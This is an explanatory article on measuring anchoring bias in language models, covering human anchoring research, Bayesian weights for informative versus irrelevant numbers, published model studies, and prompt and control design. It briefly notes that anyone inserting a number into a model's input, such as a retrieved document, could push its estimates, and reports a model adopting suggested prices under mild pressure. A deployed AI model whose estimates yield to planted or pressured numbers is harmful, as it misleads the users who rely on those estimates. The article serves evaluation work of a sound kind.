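# Testing whether a language model's numerical estimates shift with numbers in the prompt

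## What anchoring is and why it matters for answers from language models

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to move toward a number mentioned earlier, even when that number is irrelevant to the quantity being estimated. Psychologists have studied it in people for about fifty years, in guesses about geography, in prices and in prison sentences. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer the same kinds of questions. A tester can test them for anchoring by changing one number in the prompt and keeping the rest the same.

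Suppose a city engineer asks a model for the probability that a bridge repair will finish on schedule. The request passes through a ticketing system that prints "Ticket 12" at the top, and the model answers 30%. A colleague sends the same question, word for word, as ticket 88, and the model answers 45%. The case is invented, but it has the form of a real test. Nothing about the bridge differs between the two prompts, and either answer looks sensible alone, so the problem shows only when someone lays the two side by side. (A real test would repeat each prompt many times, because a model usually picks its words with some randomness and can answer identical prompts differently.)

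Prompts often contain numbers that are irrelevant to the question, such as dates, page numbers, invoice codes or the price of some other product. If these numbers affect the answers, two people with the same question and the same facts can get different probabilities, prices or doses. Anyone who can insert a number into the text a model reads could also push its estimate up or down.

An *anchor* is a number in the prompt whose effect on the estimate the tester wants to know. The ticket numbers are *irrelevant anchors* because they carry no information about the quantity. An *informative anchor*, such as a figure from a reference work, carries some evidence about the quantity. A *legitimate update* is the change in the estimate that this evidence justifies. In real prompts, it can be hard to tell which numbers should change an answer. The *baseline* is the model's set of answers to the same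 question with no anchor in the prompt. A *cue* is any text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Cues can be numerical, like an irrelevant anchor, or verbal, like a remark that the engineer is hoping for good news.

### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration in 1974. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of the participants. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65.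 Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

The *anchoring index* turns such a result into a single figure:

anchoring index = (estimate after the high anchor − estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates moved by the full distance between the anchors. For the invented bridge case, the index is 15/76, or about 0.20. Other versions of the index matter when the data are messier.

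The higher-or-lower step in the wheel experiment is a *comparative question*, which asks before the estimate whether the quantity is above or below the anchor. A number that appears without a comparison, like the ticket number, is an *incidental anchor*. An anchor is irrelevant if it tells you nothing about the quantity, however the prompt presents it. The number on the wheel was irrelevant but not incidental, because Tversky and Kahneman drew everyone's attention to it and told people to start from it.

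### Jacowitz and Kahneman's standard procedure

Both groups in the UN example saw a number, so we cannot tell from the two medians how far either group's estimates moved from what they would have been without one. The numbers 10 and 65 are also hard to adapt to other questions, because it is unclear what pair would be equally extreme for, say, the height of Mount Everest.

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, solved both problems by first asking a separate group, the calibration group, to estimate every quantity without an anchor. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's estimates, the value that 15% of them fell below, and the high anchor at the 85th. An anchor chosen this way is far from the middle estimate but is still a number that some people would give unprompted, and it is about equally extreme for a river's length and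 a city's population.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) report in *HumanStudy-Bench* that the participants were 156 students at the University of California, Berkeley, of whom 53 formed a calibration group that served as the baseline and 103 saw anchors. For each of 15 quantities, the anchored students answered a comparative question, then gave an estimate and rated their confidence on a ten-point scale. Estimates shifted toward the anchors on every item. On one question, the median estimate was 800 miles in the calibration group, 300 after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one.

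A tester can also express an anchored estimate as a percentile of the calibration group's unanchored estimates, which makes it possible to pool questions with answers in different units, such as miles, feet or people. Jacowitz and Kahneman also found an anchoring-like bias in the answers to the comparative question. Because the comparison is not a neutral way to present the number, a test that includes one measures something different from a test without one.

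### Why people anchor

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move toward a more plausible value and stop too early. They supported this with an experiment in which nobody supplied an anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result. But Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, looked for the one-directional movement away from the anchor that this explanation predicts and found no evidence of it.

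A second explanation is selective recall. When people consider whether the anchor could be right, they recall facts that fit it, and then give those facts too much weight in their estimate. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, the psychologists who developed this view, asked some people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after the age of 140. Both numbers were obviously wrong, yet the average estimates were 50 and 67. The index here is 17/131, only about 0.13, because the anchors are so far apart. This explanation also has a replication problem, because in 2019 Harris and colleagues reported failures to reproduce one of its key results.

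The remaining explanation is that people read the number as a hint. In ordinary conversation, people usually ask whether a mountain is higher than 2,000 feet only if its height is close to that. On this view, participants are updating sensibly, and their only mistake is about how the experimenter chose the number. This would explain why anchors shift estimates a lot for quantities people know little about, such as the number of babies born per day, and only a little for familiar ones, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York. People with weaker prior beliefs should change their estimates more in response to the same evidence.

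However, a 1999 result was the opposite of what we would expect from the hint account. Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson used social security numbers as anchors and then asked participants what they had thought of the numbers. About a third said they had found them informative, but the link between anchor and estimate was about four times weaker in that group than among everyone else.

A test on a language model does not have to settle this dispute, but the hint account matters for its design. A model trained on human text may well treat a number in a question as a clue to the answer, so a tester who wants an irrelevant anchor has to make clear that the number is not a hint.

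### Which human effects replicate

Anchoring has replicated well when the question directly relates the anchor to the quantity being estimated. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, the first of the "Many Labs" projects, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. Ten effects replicated consistently, including anchoring. The anchoring questions covered quantities such as the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest.

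The researchers told participants whether the quantity was higher or lower than the anchor, whereas the 1995 procedure asked them. This limits what the result can prove, because a true statement that Chicago has more than some number of inhabitants is weak evidence about its population, which makes the anchor informative. The gaps between the high and low groups were also smaller than in 1995, even though the project reported a larger standardised effect. A standardised effect is the gap divided by the spread of individual answers, so it can be larger despite a smaller gap if the answers vary less. A model whose repeated answers barely vary could easily show a large standardised effect from a small gap.

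Findings about incidental anchors have replicated much less well. In 2008, Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported that numbers that happen to be in view, such as the one on an athlete's shirt, shift people's estimates. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated one of these studies with a much larger sample and found no effect. The project covered 28 findings and 15,305 participants in total, with each protocol run in about half of its 125 samples. Two large preregistered studies also failed to reproduce an anchoring effect from numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice.

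Some incidental effects may be real but small. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, discusses an analysis of 1,477 sales at classic car auctions, in which the price of each car slightly influenced the price of the next (a standardised effect of about 0.2). Unlike a ticket number, however, the earlier price was for a car, and bidders had just been paying attention to it.

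Anchoring also seems less reliable when people can see that the number is random. In a well-known 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for a bottle of wine and other goods. Students with higher digits then named higher maximum prices. A later replication with a very similar design produced similar results, but two others, in which participants could see that the number was random, found no effect. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) found that the overall effect across 53 studies of this kind was moderate, and smaller than the early reports suggested.

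*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten in the journal *Management Science*, gives the broadest current picture, combining 2,601 results. The average effect is large, at 0.825 standard deviations, and it stays large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings. About 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences among the studies rather than sampling error, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular set-up. The effect was reduced or absent for incidental anchors, for anchors on a different dimension from the answer (such as a length before a question about a price), and for random numbers, such as those from the wheel of fortune in the textbook example.

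In the combined studies, anchoring effects were smaller when people had an incentive to be accurate. *50 Years of Anchoring*, the preprint of the same analysis, reports a new preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that found no such difference. In that experiment, the size of the effect did depend on whether the anchor and the estimate were in the same dimension, and on how much people knew about the subject.

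### What a test on a model measures

None of this shows how strongly a given model will anchor. Liu and colleagues tested ten language models on reconstructions of 12 classic experiments, including Jacowitz and Kahneman's, and compared the results with the human data. Across all the experiments, the correlation between effect sizes in people and in a model was never above 0.31. The models tended either to reproduce a human effect closely or to miss it almost entirely. These figures pool many effects and do not isolate anchoring, but they are a good reason to test each model directly rather than rely on the human numbers.

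An anchoring test checks for *invariance*, meaning that the estimate stays the same when only an irrelevant number in the prompt changes. This is different from accuracy. For example, African countries make up 28% of the United Nations (54 of 193 members). A model that answers 40% whether the prompt contains 10 or 65 is perfectly invariant but wrong by 12 percentage points both times. A model that answers 25% with the 10 and 31% with the 65 is off by only about 3 points each time, but the irrelevant number is affecting its answers, and its anchoring index is 6/55, or about 0.11. An anchoring test would favour the first model even though the second is more accurate.

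A model can be invariant to irrelevant numbers and still update on relevant ones. Suppose the engineer adds that the same contractor finished 34 of its last 40 repairs on schedule. That number is relevant, and a model that still answers 30% has ignored good evidence. *Source selectivity* measures this difference as the anchoring index for informative anchors minus the index for irrelevant ones. A model with indices of 0.6 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.5. A model that ignores every number in the prompt has a perfect index of 0 for irrelevant anchors, but its selectivity is also 0.

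That second failure is a particular worry with *consistency training*, which trains a model to respond to a prompt containing a cue as it would without the cue. If all the training examples contain useless numbers, the model can do well on them by ignoring numbers altogether.

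## Deciding which numbers should change the answer

Anchoring bias is the difference between how far a model's estimate moves in response to a number and how far a rational estimator's would. A tester therefore has to work out the rational shift for each number before writing any prompts. An anchoring index of 0.2 is an error if the number came from a random generator, but it may be right if the number came from a survey.

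### How far a rational estimator moves

A rational estimator starts with a prior, which is its best guess before it sees the number, and a standard deviation that expresses how unsure it is of that guess. The source of the number has a standard deviation too, which expresses how far its figures usually fall from the truth. Suppose both kinds of error follow a bell curve, are independent of each other and do not lean in either direction. Bayes' rule then gives a weighted average:

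new estimate = prior estimate + w × (source's figure − prior estimate)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + source variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and w is the weight on the source. The weight w is close to 1 when the estimator has little information and the source is accurate, and close to 0 when the estimator has a lot of information and the source is inaccurate.

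Suppose someone thinks a town library lends 200 books a day, with a standard deviation of 40. The local newspaper reports 300, and its figures of this sort have a standard deviation of 80. The variances are 1,600 and 6,400, so w is 1,600/8,000, or 0.2. The estimate should move a fifth of the way from 200 to 300, so the legitimate update is 20 books, to 220.

Now suppose the 300 came from a random-number generator. The generator would be just as likely to print 300 whether the library lent 50 books a day or 500, so the number is not evidence for either rate. This is the limiting case of a source with infinite variance, so the weight is 0 and the estimate stays at 200.

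The weight is also the correct anchoring index. If the newspaper had printed 100 instead of 300, the estimate would have been 180 instead of 220, so the index for this pair of anchors is (220 − 180) ÷ (300 − 100), or 0.2. Any other pair would give the same result, because the prior estimate cancels out of the subtraction. An index of 0.5 for the newspaper is therefore 0.3 too high, and an index of 0 means the model's estimate didn't respond to evidence that should have changed it. For the random generator, the correct index is 0.

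The correct index is zero only when the anchor is irrelevant or the estimator is already certain of the answer. An estimator that is certain has a prior variance of 0, so w is 0 for every source, however good. This second case complicates several of the results below.

The formula also breaks down for extreme numbers. If the newspaper reported 3,000 books a day, the formula would give a new estimate of 760, but a sensible reader would suspect a misprint and stay near 200. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) argues that, in general, the correct Bayesian response to a stated value can't be determined without a model of its source. In its example, an observer is told the probability of an event and then watches some outcomes. An observer who allows that the source may be wrong should keep the stated probability while the outcomes are compatible with it and drop it once they are not. Strong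 prior knowledge can discredit a figure in the same way. This is another reason to choose anchors within the plausible range, as Jacowitz and Kahneman did with their 15th and 85th percentiles.

The tester rarely knows either standard deviation, but can estimate the source's from its track record, if it has one, and the model's from the spread of its answers. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) used the spread of answers this way in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. They asked nine models to estimate lengths, locations and distances from text, from images and from both together. They used the variance of a model's answers to text alone and to images alone to calculate how a Bayesian estimator would weight the two in combination. The equivalent here is the variance of the baseline answers. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the tester would then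 conclude that the model should ignore all evidence. It may be safer to put both standard deviations into the prompt, though the test then looks more like a statistics exercise than an ordinary question.

### When the anchor is the only information

Both the correct index and the measured one depend on how much the model already knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran several classic psychology experiments on language models to find out whether the models were reproducing results described in their training data. The anchoring experiment used gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. Half the conditions used general-knowledge quantities, and the other half used quantities Bose had made up, such as figures for invented commodities. Within each half, Bose varied whether the prompt described the task as a study of anchoring bias, and whether it gave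 the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. Each of the 12 conditions had 150 to 160 scored answers.

The median anchoring index was 0.000 in all six conditions for the familiar facts, where the anchor typically had no effect on the model's answer. It ranged from 0.90 to 1.01 for the invented quantities, where the model essentially repeated the anchor. Bose uses a figure of about 0.49 for people.

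The second result may look like extreme bias. The model had no answer of its own, so it returned whatever number the prompt contained. It did so even when the prompt announced a study of anchoring bias, and that announcement slightly raised the index.

But Bose gives equal weight to another reading, in which the model sensibly used the only signal it had. The formula supports this if the anchor carried some information. With a prior standard deviation of 1,000 and a source standard deviation of 80, w is 0.99, so someone who has never heard of a commodity and knows one rough figure for its price should answer very close to that figure. The results on familiar facts fit too, because a model that knows the answer has a prior variance near 0 and its estimate should not move. About 3 to 4% of the answers on invented quantities also resemble the misprint case, because the anchor was implausibly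 small and the model rejected it with an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

But if the anchor was irrelevant, the correct index is 0 no matter how little the model knows. A model with no information can decline to answer or make a wild guess, but its guesses should not depend on which random number it saw. So an index of 0.95 on an invented quantity could be nearly perfect or nearly as bad as possible, depending on whether the model had reason to think the number was informative.

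Bose suggests items of graded familiarity as a way to separate the two readings, but had not yet run them. These would be quantities that the model knows roughly, such as the length of a minor river. If it weighs evidence sensibly, the index should rise smoothly as its knowledge gets worse. For a source with a standard deviation of 80, the correct values are:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Correct index, informative anchor | Correct index, irrelevant anchor |
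|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 160 | 0.80 | 0 |

A model that copies the anchor whenever it cannot recall the fact would instead jump from about 0 to about 1, with little in between. A smooth rise would not rule out bias, though, because people also anchor more on unfamiliar quantities, and a biased estimator could show the same slope. The last column of the table, where the same graded items come with plainly random numbers, would distinguish a rational estimator from a biased one. The rational estimator would stay at 0 in every row, while the biased one would still drift upward as its knowledge ran out.

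### The same number from two sources

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) varied the stated origin of the number. For each of 50 factual questions with known numerical answers, Jhang set a high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor at the true value divided by 1.5. If the truth was 120, the anchors were 180 and 80. Each anchor appeared in two prompts. One described it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and included a comparative question. The other attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". A fifth prompt, with no anchor, supplied the baseline.

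Both versions use the same numbers, so the size of the numbers cannot explain a difference between them. Jhang calculated an anchoring index for each version on a logarithmic scale, then used the two indices to calculate source selectivity. The table covers prompts for a single direct answer; Jhang also tried prompts for five weighted estimates. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The last column gives the share of 20 unanchored pilot answers that Jhang counted as showing prior knowledge of the true value.

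| Model | Index, random number | Index, reference source | Source selectivity | Truth already known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) | 85% |
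| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) | 15% |

(The reference-source figure for gpt-oss-120B leaves out one question, so that row does not subtract exactly.)

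GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved roughly as they should. Their answers barely responded to the random numbers, but when the same numbers came from a reference source, the answers moved a little under half as far as the numbers did. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had an average index of 0.95 for random numbers, but the interval runs from below 0 to above 2, which is too wide to conclude much about the model.

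The interval for gpt-oss-120B is nearly as wide, although its median on familiar facts in Bose's test was exactly 0. This is probably partly because Jhang averaged across questions, and a few extreme answers can shift an average a lot without affecting a median. Jhang also put most prompts to each model only once, so any randomness in a single answer directly affected the result.

The high selectivity of the first two models is hard to judge because every reference figure in the test was wrong by a factor of 1.5. A model that can answer correctly without help has good reason to ignore both the random number and the reference source, and its selectivity would then be 0. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have done this at the high reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Sol answered most questions correctly in the pilot round but still shifted by 0.43 toward false figures in the main test, which could mean that it relied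 on them too much. Jhang therefore treats selectivity as a measure of how a model responds to the description of a source, not of how accurate the model is.

Prior knowledge also makes the low indices for random numbers less impressive, because a model that remembers the answer can score 0 without judging whether the anchor is relevant. Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings for this reason. Of the models in the table, only Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120B were formally tested for an effect of random numbers. Neither test found an effect, but the gpt-oss-120B data were too noisy to rule one out.

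A tester can avoid much of this problem by running the baseline first. If the model gives the true value every time, the tester learns little from the question about how the model treats sources. Questions are much more useful when the model's answers vary but aren't absurd.

### Whether a number in a question is ever irrelevant

The hint account of anchoring leads to a more general objection to calling any of these numbers irrelevant. On that account, as *Anchoring Revisited* describes it, people expect a cooperative experimenter to offer anchors close to the correct answer. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, which includes saying only what is relevant. If a model has learned the same expectation from human text, moving toward the anchor is a legitimate update, and the tester was wrong to call the anchor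 irrelevant.

This objection seems right to me for a bare comparative question, especially about an invented quantity, where the number in the question may be all there is to go on. It fails once the prompt states that the number is random, because the reason for including the number then has nothing to do with the quantity. Psychologists also tell human participants that the numbers are random. According to *Anchoring effect*, a textbook-style chapter on the standard procedure, experimenters tell participants that they are helping to pretest a general-knowledge questionnaire and that a device like a wheel of fortune chose the numbers. They explain that the numbers were chosen randomly to minimise their influence on the answers.

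A reader might reasonably have some doubt about such a statement in a setting that looks like a test, but that doubt justifies only a small shift. If a model gives a 10% chance that the supposedly random number is really a hint, the correct index is roughly a tenth of what it would be for a genuine hint. That is 0.02 instead of 0.2 in the library example, and only about 0.1 for an invented quantity, where a genuine hint deserves nearly full weight. An index of 0.9 after a clear statement of random origin would be justified only if the model were almost sure that the statement was false.

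People seldom state in a real prompt that a number, such as a ticket number, is unrelated to the question. But the assumption that a number is relevant applies to what a person chooses to say, and much of the text in a prompt is there because software added it or someone pasted in a whole document. Page numbers and invoice codes appear for obvious reasons unrelated to the question. A tester can reasonably expect a model to recognise this, as a human clerk would. That expectation is weaker when the user typed the number into the question.

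### Guesses, earlier figures and list prices

Many numbers fall between the random generator and the reference work, and their correct weight is uncertain. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) names five features that should affect how much credence a claim receives: who the source is, how reliable it has been, how good its present evidence is, whether that evidence is independent of other evidence, and when the events took place. These features help with the most common cases, though they do not produce a value for w.

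A user's guess can be strong or weak evidence depending on what the user has seen. Someone who guesses that their own boiler is 15 years old has stood in front of it. Someone who guesses the population of Chad probably knows less than the model does. Independence matters too. If the user and the model both got their ideas from the same few articles, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the guess adds less than its accuracy suggests. The general formula is

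w = (prior variance − covariance) ÷ (prior variance + source variance − 2 × covariance)

where the covariance measures how far the two errors go together. With the standard deviations of 40 and 80 from the library example and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the covariance is 1,600 and w falls from 0.2 to exactly 0. A guess that looked mildly informative should not move the estimate at all.

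When a question has a single exact answer, the weight a reported number deserves depends on how often the source is right and how likely it is to make that particular mistake. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose the calculator is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 100 wrong values. Its report should then multiply the odds of 137 against 127 by 400. If instead half of its errors in such a case are this particular one, the factor is only 8. The same reasoning applies to a user who repeats a common misconception.

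A rational estimator multiplies its prior odds by this factor and doesn't otherwise change them. Kawada and Kellis found that models also discount their own prior. On arithmetic problems, nine models gave their initial view a weight between 0.20 and 0.65, whereas a rational estimator would give it a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.5, prior odds of 100 to 1 count as only 10 to 1. The models kept more of their initial view when the proposed answer came in a user's sentence than when a tool returned the same value. A calculator deserves more trust than a user's arithmetic, and a rational estimator would reflect that in the factor for the evidence rather than by discounting the prior. Because models discount their prior, they may over-update even on anchors that deserve some weight.

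A user's number is sometimes an instruction rather than evidence. If the user writes "assume the library lends 300 books a day", the model should answer 300, whatever its own estimate would be. *Same Answer, Different Future* notes that an instruction to assume a value applies regardless of the evidence. A tester should leave such prompts out of an anchoring test, because the index would give the worst possible score to a model that correctly adopts the user's number.

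Whether a figure from an earlier turn of the conversation should change the answer depends on what it measured and where it came from. A figure for a different quantity is usually irrelevant, although one flat's rent does provide information about the rent next door. The model's own earlier estimate of the same quantity contains no new evidence. If the model repeats that estimate, the earlier figure may have influenced it, or it may have reached the same answer again from the same knowledge. The tester can check by asking the question in a fresh conversation, and by replacing the earlier estimate with a different one to see whether the new answer moves towards it. A figure from a document or a tool is evidence, but it may be out of date.

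List prices are informative but biased, because the seller often knows more about the item than anyone else and also gains from a high estimate. The formula doesn't account for this bias, so the tester has to correct for it first. If sellers of this kind typically ask 10% more than they get, a list price of 330 is evidence for a value of 300, and the estimate should move toward 300. A model that ignores list prices loses useful information, while one that adopts any suggested price under mild pressure, as Claude often did in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), gives such prices far too much weight.

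In all of these cases, the direction of a change is usually easier to predict than its size. Ma and colleagues based one of their scores on this. They made an image blurrier, or gave the model a longer history of earlier trials, and checked whether its answers then relied more on prior expectations, as they should. They scored only the direction of the change, because the right size depends on how well each model perceives the image in the first place. A model that put more than 90% of its weight on the prior got no credit, since it was practically ignoring the image.

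An anchoring test can use the same approach. The tester may not know whether the correct index for a list price is 0.3 or 0.6, but can predict that an independent appraisal should move the estimate more than a stranger's guess, and that either should move it less when the model has good data of its own. It is best to write these predictions down before seeing any answers, since almost any shift can be made to look reasonable afterwards. If informed people disagree even about which direction a number should move the estimate, that number should stay out of the set where the estimate should not change. This matters more if the prompts will later be used as training data, because a model that learns to ignore list prices will no longer update on them when it should.

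## Writing the test prompts

An anchoring test changes only a number in the prompt. The sentence containing the number and the number's position can also shift the estimate, so the tester has to choose both deliberately and keep them constant. The examples below return to the town library and assume that the tester has a real library's lending records.

### The questions

A good question leaves the model unsure and has an answer the tester can check. Bose's indices were 0 for familiar facts and about 1 for invented quantities, so questions at either extreme reveal little about bias. Without a checkable answer, the tester can see that an anchor moved the estimate, but not whether the estimate got better or worse.

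Facts from reference works are the easiest to check, but a model may have memorised them. Classic anchoring questions are especially risky because the training data may also include the experiment. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes a test of 12 models on 20 questions in the style of Jacowitz and Kahneman, including one about the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica. A model could do well on that question by remembering the temperature or by recognising a well-known test.

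Writing new questions only partly solves this, since a new question can ask about a fact the model already knows. Jhang took 36 questions from SynAnchors, a published set of anchoring questions, and wrote 24 more. Jhang used 10 of the 60 to develop the prompts and the other 50 for the test, and several models still knew most of the answers. Unpublished records, and figures that appeared after the model's training ended, are safer. If nobody has published a library's daily loans, for example, a model has to estimate them from what it knows about libraries and small towns.

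Some tests ask for decisions that have no correct answer, so they can measure only invariance. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) asked 20 models to act as managers and decide what percentage of a resource, such as a marketing budget, to allocate. Questions like this are easy to produce in bulk. The researchers had GPT-4o fill the gaps in a template for 200 management scenarios. They checked 300 of their tests by hand, covering all 30 biases in the study, and found three with serious flaws. The models had to pick from 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. On this scale, a shift of 3 points can disappear or show up as a shift of 10, a problem that an open numerical answer avoids.

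A pilot round can screen questions from any source by asking each one about 20 times without an anchor and removing those with constant or wildly scattered answers. The final baseline should come from new answers, because the pilot answers were used to select the questions.

### The anchors

Suppose the unanchored answers to the library question average 200 books a day, with 15% below 160 and 15% above 240. Jacowitz and Kahneman's percentile rule gives anchors of 160 and 240. Jhang's rule divides and multiplies the true figure by 1.5, so if the library's records show 210 books a day, the anchors are 140 and 315.

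The percentile rule keeps both anchors within the range of the model's own estimates, and it works even when the true value is unknown. However, each model gets its own pair of anchors, which makes models harder to compare. The rule also fails for a model that gives the same answer every time, because the high and low anchors are then identical. Percentiles from human participants are no substitute, since a model's estimates may be far more or less accurate than theirs.

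Anchors set at multiples of the true value are the same for every model and require no pilot work. But if a model's own estimate is far from the truth, the anchors can both fall on the same side of it. For example, if its unanchored answers cluster around 400, then 140 and 315 are both low anchors, and the test doesn't measure the effect of a high one.

Calling such numbers random is also a problem because a number that always lies within a factor of 1.5 of the truth is good evidence, whatever the prompt says about its origin. A model that copied it every time would never be off by more than that factor, which may be better than its own guesses. A model can't learn this pattern if it sees each prompt in a separate conversation, but it might if it is trained on thousands of such prompts.

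The tester can avoid the false label by actually drawing the numbers at random, as Malberg and colleagues did with a program that generated values such as 87%. Some numbers will then fall very close to the baseline and others absurdly far from it, so the test needs more prompts.

Anchor distance is worth choosing carefully under any of these rules, because extreme anchors can produce a small index even when the estimates shift a lot, as in the Gandhi experiment. Using one near pair and one far pair shows how much the result depends on distance.

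### Ways to deliver the number

The same 240 can enter the prompt in several ways:

| Delivery | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparative question | "Did the library lend more or fewer than 240 books?" |
| Number embedded in the background text | "The library stands next to a car park with 240 spaces." |
| Number in a label | "Ticket 240" at the top of the prompt |
| Earlier turn of the conversation | The user asks about a 240-page novel, then about the library |
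| Retrieved document | A search tool adds a council report that mentions 240 new street lamps |

The comparative question makes the model use the number and allows comparison with the classic human experiments. It also usually gives the largest effect. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), the source of SynAnchors, numbers without a comparison anchored models less. But a bare comparison sounds like a hint, so the prompt has to explain where the number came from.

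The other four deliveries use incidental anchors, which are closer to what happens in real prompts. A number in a label is the most clearly irrelevant, but it probably has a small effect, so the tester needs many prompts to detect it. Numbers in the background text look more natural but are hard to make uninformative. For example, a car park with 240 spaces suggests a fairly large town, and libraries in larger towns lend more books. Before using a number, the tester can ask a few people whether they can infer anything about the answer from it.

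Putting the number in an earlier turn lets the tester check whether it carries over to the next task. The tester should write the model's earlier reply and paste it into every version, because otherwise the conversations will differ in more than the number. Challenging the model after it has answered, as *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* does with "Are you sure?", is a different test, because it mixes the effect of the number with social pressure.

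Tests that use retrieved documents matter most for systems that search before they answer, and for anyone worried about planted numbers. Versions of the document should differ only in the number.

Borjigin, Hermann, Cyron and Aydin compared delivery routes directly in AnchorBench, a benchmark they presented at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. Their findings appear on lonepatient.top (2026), a daily listing of new papers. They tested 14 models, ten with downloadable weights and four leading commercial ones, and varied how the anchor reached the model and whether it was plausible or irrelevant. The size of the effect depended strongly on the route. On the routes with stronger effects, plausible anchors usually shifted answers more than irrelevant ones. Anchors further from the answer that the evidence supported generally had less influence, most clearly on two routes that the benchmark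 calls External and RAG (retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step adds documents to the prompt).

Most of this is compatible with sensible updating. It is more worrying that even the leading commercial models that answered over 95% of the questions correctly without an anchor moved toward plausible anchors, since they had little reason to move. But the benchmark counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 points of the true value, so some of these models may have been less certain than the 95% suggests.

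Because the effect depends on how the number enters the prompt, a good result with one method is weak evidence about the others. A model whose estimates don't shift with ticket numbers may still shift them toward a number in a retrieved document.

### Position in the prompt

*Bias by Necessity* also varied where the anchor appeared. Each prompt had eight sentences of context. The anchor could be in any of them, and the others gave background information.

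This design shows whether position matters, but not why. In a context of fixed length, the first sentence is also the furthest from the question, and the last is the closest. If an anchor in the first sentence has a weak effect, the cause could be its distance from the question or something about the opening of a prompt. To separate the two, a tester can keep the anchor in the first sentence and put three, seven or fifteen sentences of filler after it. The filler must not contain numbers. Malberg and colleagues took the same precaution in their anchoring test, telling GPT-4o to write the situation descriptions without any numbers.

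Unless the test is about position, the number should be in the same place in every version of the prompt, and that place should match real use. A ticket number, for example, could go at the top.

### Controls

A tester can calculate an anchoring index from one prompt with a high anchor and one with a low anchor, because the effects of anything the two prompts share cancel out. The tester also needs the baseline, and often two further controls, to measure how far each anchor moved the estimate.

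One control prompt repeats the anchor sentence without its number: "A random-number generator with no connection to the library produced a number." The other adds an irrelevant fact of similar length without a number, such as "The library's front door is green, and its windows face the market square." This non-numerical distractor shows whether any extra sentence changes the answer.

Suppose the average estimates are as follows:

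| Prompt | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 |
| Distractor about the front door | 199 |
| Anchor sentence without a number | 190 |
| Low anchor, 160 | 186 |
| High anchor, 240 | 194 |

The estimates with both anchors are below the baseline. The control without a number shows that mentioning a random-number generator lowers the estimate by 10 books, perhaps because it makes the model more cautious. Relative to that control, the low anchor lowers the estimate by 4 books and the high anchor raises it by 4. The anchoring index is (194 − 186) ÷ 80, or 0.1, with or without the controls, but the controls are needed to separate the effect of the sentence from that of the number.

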